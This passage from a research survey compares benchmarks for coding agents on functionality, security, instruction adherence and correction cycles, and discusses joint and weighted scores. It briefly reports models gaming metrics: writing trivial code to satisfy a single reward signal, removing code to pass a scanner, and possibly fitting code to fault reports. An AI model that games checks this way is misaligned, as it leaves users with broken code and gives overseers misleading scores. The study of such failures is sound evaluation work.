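A researcher can score the same run in several ways, so separate measures don't require separate benchmarks. The benchmarks have nevertheless developed separately for practical reasons.

Most security benchmarks give the agent no security instructions. Farinha notes this of CWEval, SecureVibeBench, DualGauge and BaxBench's standard prompt, and it is also true of LSCBench. The omission is deliberate, but it makes it impossible to score whether the agent follows security instructions.

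Instruction-following benchmarks have the opposite gap and do little to test whether code is secure. Zhong and colleagues check their 30 instructions with programs that inspect the code's style and structure, but they don't test the code with attacks. Dang and colleagues include a rule in their benchmark, SWE-CC, only if it is mandatory, governs the agent's own actions and names something a checker can open. Those conditions suit rules about documentation and commit messages better than a requirement that code withstand attack. *Harness-IF* (2026) likewise builds 60 coding tasks around a library of 642 rules.

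A benchmark that counts correction cycles needs rules for who reports faults to the agent, how much detail they give and when the agent must stop. Benchmarks that score a single submission have no such rules. Patir and colleagues, for example, began their evaluation only after the agents had finished, so the agents never learned which attacks had succeeded.

The table shows which results the main benchmarks report. RepoNormBench, from *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), tests whether agents follow a project's usual practices.

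| Benchmark | Works | Secure | Instructions followed | Correction cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | yes | no | no | no |
| *Asleep at the Keyboard?* | no | yes | no | no |
| CWEval, BaxBench, DualGauge | yes | yes | no | no |
| SecureVibeBench, SusVibes, LSCBench | yes | yes | no | no |
| MT-Sec | yes | yes | no | no (always three messages) |
| SWE-IF | yes | no | yes | no |
| SWE-CC | yes | no | yes | no |
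| RepoNormBench | yes | no | yes | no (time and tokens instead) |
| FeedbackEval | yes | no | no | yes |

None of them reports all four.

### What scoring on different tasks misses

The main objection to separate benchmarks is that they can hide a loss of functionality, as SafeCoder's original tests did.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, scored the same programs for both security and functionality. One method they tested, PromSec, revises the prompt until a scanner finds no problems in the resulting code. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, PromSec raised the share of programs in which the scanner Bandit found no vulnerabilities from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the joint score, based on three scanners, fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. Dai and colleagues also examined 63 programs by another model, DeepSeek-Coder, that worked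 but were vulnerable before PromSec was applied and were clean but broken afterward. In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code.

In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) cite a similar drop for SVEN, a method that steers a model towards secure code. Its security rate was 71.9%, but its joint score was 29.1%. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) makes the same objection to earlier work that took its functional scores from HumanEval or MBPP. Running a scanner on solutions to those benchmarks wouldn't help, because the tasks are simple and nearly all solutions count as secure.

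Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of code quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. In nearly three out of ten cases where a study reported an improvement, it did not report the effect on correctness.

### Scoring one run on all four measures

A middle course is to keep the four scores separate but take them from the same run. For the download endpoint, this could work as follows:

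1. The evaluator puts the path rule in AGENTS.md and gives the agent the task.
2. When the agent stops, the evaluator saves a copy of its first submission. Functional tests request ordinary files, including `invoices/march.pdf`, and security tests request `../uploads_private/keys.txt`. A separate check looks for code that resolves the path and compares it with the upload folder.
3. If a test fails, the evaluator reports the fault and the agent revises its code, up to a fixed limit. The evaluator counts the cycles.
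4. A final set of tests, which played no part in the feedback, scores the finished code.

Saving the first submission prevents feedback from inflating the first-attempt scores. The new tests in step 4 detect whether an agent has fitted its code to the fault reports.

Running the same tasks again without the rule would show whether the agent notices the risk by itself. This resolves the conflict between benchmarks that withhold security instructions and those that need them, but doubles the number of runs. Wu and colleagues did something similar with their reminder but didn't score adherence.

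RepoNormBench comes close to this design for ordinary project rules. It uses 121 tasks from six Python projects to measure compliance with each project's practices, functional correctness, and the time and tokens used. Patir and colleagues score the same code on function, resistance to attack, and use of secure-coding principles. Neither study measures correction cycles.

The adherence check is probably the hardest part to build. Voria and colleagues obtained checking scripts for fewer than half of the security instructions, so a benchmark limited to instructions with working scripts would leave out many that developers write. A judging model could cover more of them but would add its own errors.

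### The case for a single score

However many measures a researcher reports, somebody eventually has to use them to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing the code. The joint score is an explicit rule for making that decision, which makes it easier to criticise than an unstated rule.

The joint score also gives no credit for broken code. While building LSCBench, Wu and colleagues tested 762 candidate tasks with an agent that did nothing. The agent avoided a complete failure on eight of them, mostly because the service couldn't start and so no attack could succeed. They removed the scenarios containing those tasks, but the joint score would have counted the empty submissions as failures anyway. Kadam describes a related problem in training: models rewarded on a single automated quality signal learned to write trivial code. Requiring the code to pass functional tests as well makes that shortcut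 much less useful.

These are good reasons to report the joint score, but they don't support averaging all four measures. Code must both work and be secure, and failing either condition blocks the release. In an average, a high functional score can make up for a leaked password file. The joint score also leaves out things some developers care about, such as whether the agent ran the scanner before committing, or how many hours a reviewer spent finding faults. Someone trying to improve an agent also needs to know more than how often it failed.

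*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) makes the joint condition stricter by accepting a program only if it passes every scanner and functional test. This catches more vulnerabilities, but each added scanner can also reject good code with a false alarm.

The best evidence for a weighted average comes from Zhong and colleagues, who compared models' scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Its users have cast more than 800,000 votes on coding questions. A mix of functional correctness and instruction following matched the ratings better than either measure alone, so a composite can help predict what people prefer.

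On practical programming tasks, however, the best weight for instruction following was 40% when Zhong and colleagues compared the sizes of the scores and 70% when they compared only the rankings. They also chose the weight using the same ratings they used to judge it, and the candidates included 0% and 100%, so the best mix could not have done worse than either measure alone. The bigger problem for security is that the voters compare answers without attacking the code. An endpoint that leaks files can look good to them, so their votes can't determine how much weight security deserves.

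### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks and both solve every one within a limit of five correction cycles. To put the cycles on the same scale as the other measures, an evaluator divides the mean number of cycles by the limit and subtracts the result from 1.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| First submission works | 90% | 70% |
| Secure share of working first submissions | 40% | 70% |
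| Adherence rate | 60% | 70% |
| Mean correction cycles | 1 | 2 |
| Cycles converted to a score | 80% | 60% |

The winner depends on the weights, listed here in the order works, secure, adherence, cycles:

| Weights | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 30% | 74 | 67 |
| 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 60 | 69 |

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the ranking can depend on the cycle limit. If the limit were ten cycles and the agents did exactly the same work, their cycle scores would rise to 90% and 80%, and Agent Y would lead 72.5 to 70 with equal weights.

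The joint score for first submissions does not use these weights, and Agent Y leads on it by 49% to 36%. It is the right comparison for a developer who ships whatever passes the functional tests, because 54% of Agent X's first submissions work but are vulnerable, compared with 21% of Agent Y's. A developer with a thorough security reviewer might still prefer Agent X, which needs half as many corrections to reach an acceptable result. With separate scores, each developer can choose the agent that suits them. If one agent were better on all four measures, any set of positive weights would rank it first.

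Even with only two measures, how a formula treats partial success can change the ranking of methods. Dai and colleagues consider the joint score too strict, because a secure program that fails one functional test may need only a small fix. They propose SAFE, a score that gives secure programs partial credit based on the share of functional tests they pass. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.38, and a vulnerable program gets 0. On one of their two benchmarks, using the model CodeLlama, the method CodeGuard+ beat PromSec on the joint score but lost to it on SAFE.

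### Two proposals for what to report

Patir and colleagues recommend four measures: pass@k, the joint score, the conditional score, and compliance with secure-coding principles. Each makes up for a weakness in another. For example, the joint score doesn't show which defence stopped the attack, but the compliance measure helps identify it.

The four figures contain less information than they seem to. With one run per task, readers can calculate the conditional score from the joint score and pass@1. The compliance figure isn't an adherence rate, because it counts unrequested defences. The four figures also leave out correction cycles, even though Patir and colleagues argue that future agents should receive the results of failed attacks and repair their code.

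Farinha proposes measuring conformance, the share of applicable security requirements that the code satisfies, with a link from each requirement to the code that implements it. He would report conformance alongside security test results. He plans a study that records separately whether each requirement reached the model, whether the code cites it and whether the code satisfies it. When a requirement is unmet, knowing whether it reached the model would help show whether the fault lies in the delivery or in the model.

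One of his examples shows what such a measure might add. The task was to write a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The code written with the requirements rejected any position above 100,000. The code written without them had no limit, and when tested with a value of 10^15, it ran until the harness stopped it after 60 seconds. The benchmark's judge passed both versions. But the requirement cited in the code mentions only "controlled failure", not a limit, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the unlimited version violated it.

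Farinha argues that the links are already measurable. Of the 28 applications generated with his requirements, 27 had requirement numbers cited in their code. For requirements that correspond to a single defence, 95% of the citations appeared in files that contained that defence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text search can't show whether a defence works and some defences were in almost every file. For example, 25 of the 28 files had a general error handler, so even a meaningless citation of it would usually have counted as correct. Citations can also mislead a judging model. In two of 371 security verdicts in his DualGauge experiment, the judge gave a requirement number in a comment as its reason for passing the code.

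| | Patir and colleagues' four figures | Farinha's conformance with security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code works | yes | not part of the proposal |
| Code is secure | yes, by attack | yes, by the benchmark's tests |
| Agent followed its instructions | no, only whether the code uses known principles | yes, if the agent received the requirements |
| Correction cycles | no | no |
| Main thing to build | a list of valid defences for each attack | a list of applicable requirements for each task |

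Each proposal depends on a list that somebody has to write, and a gap in that list can make the verdict misleading. Farinha's planned study would take its requirements from established standards instead of his own manual, and experts would check the code without knowing how it was produced. This would remove much of his conflict of interest.
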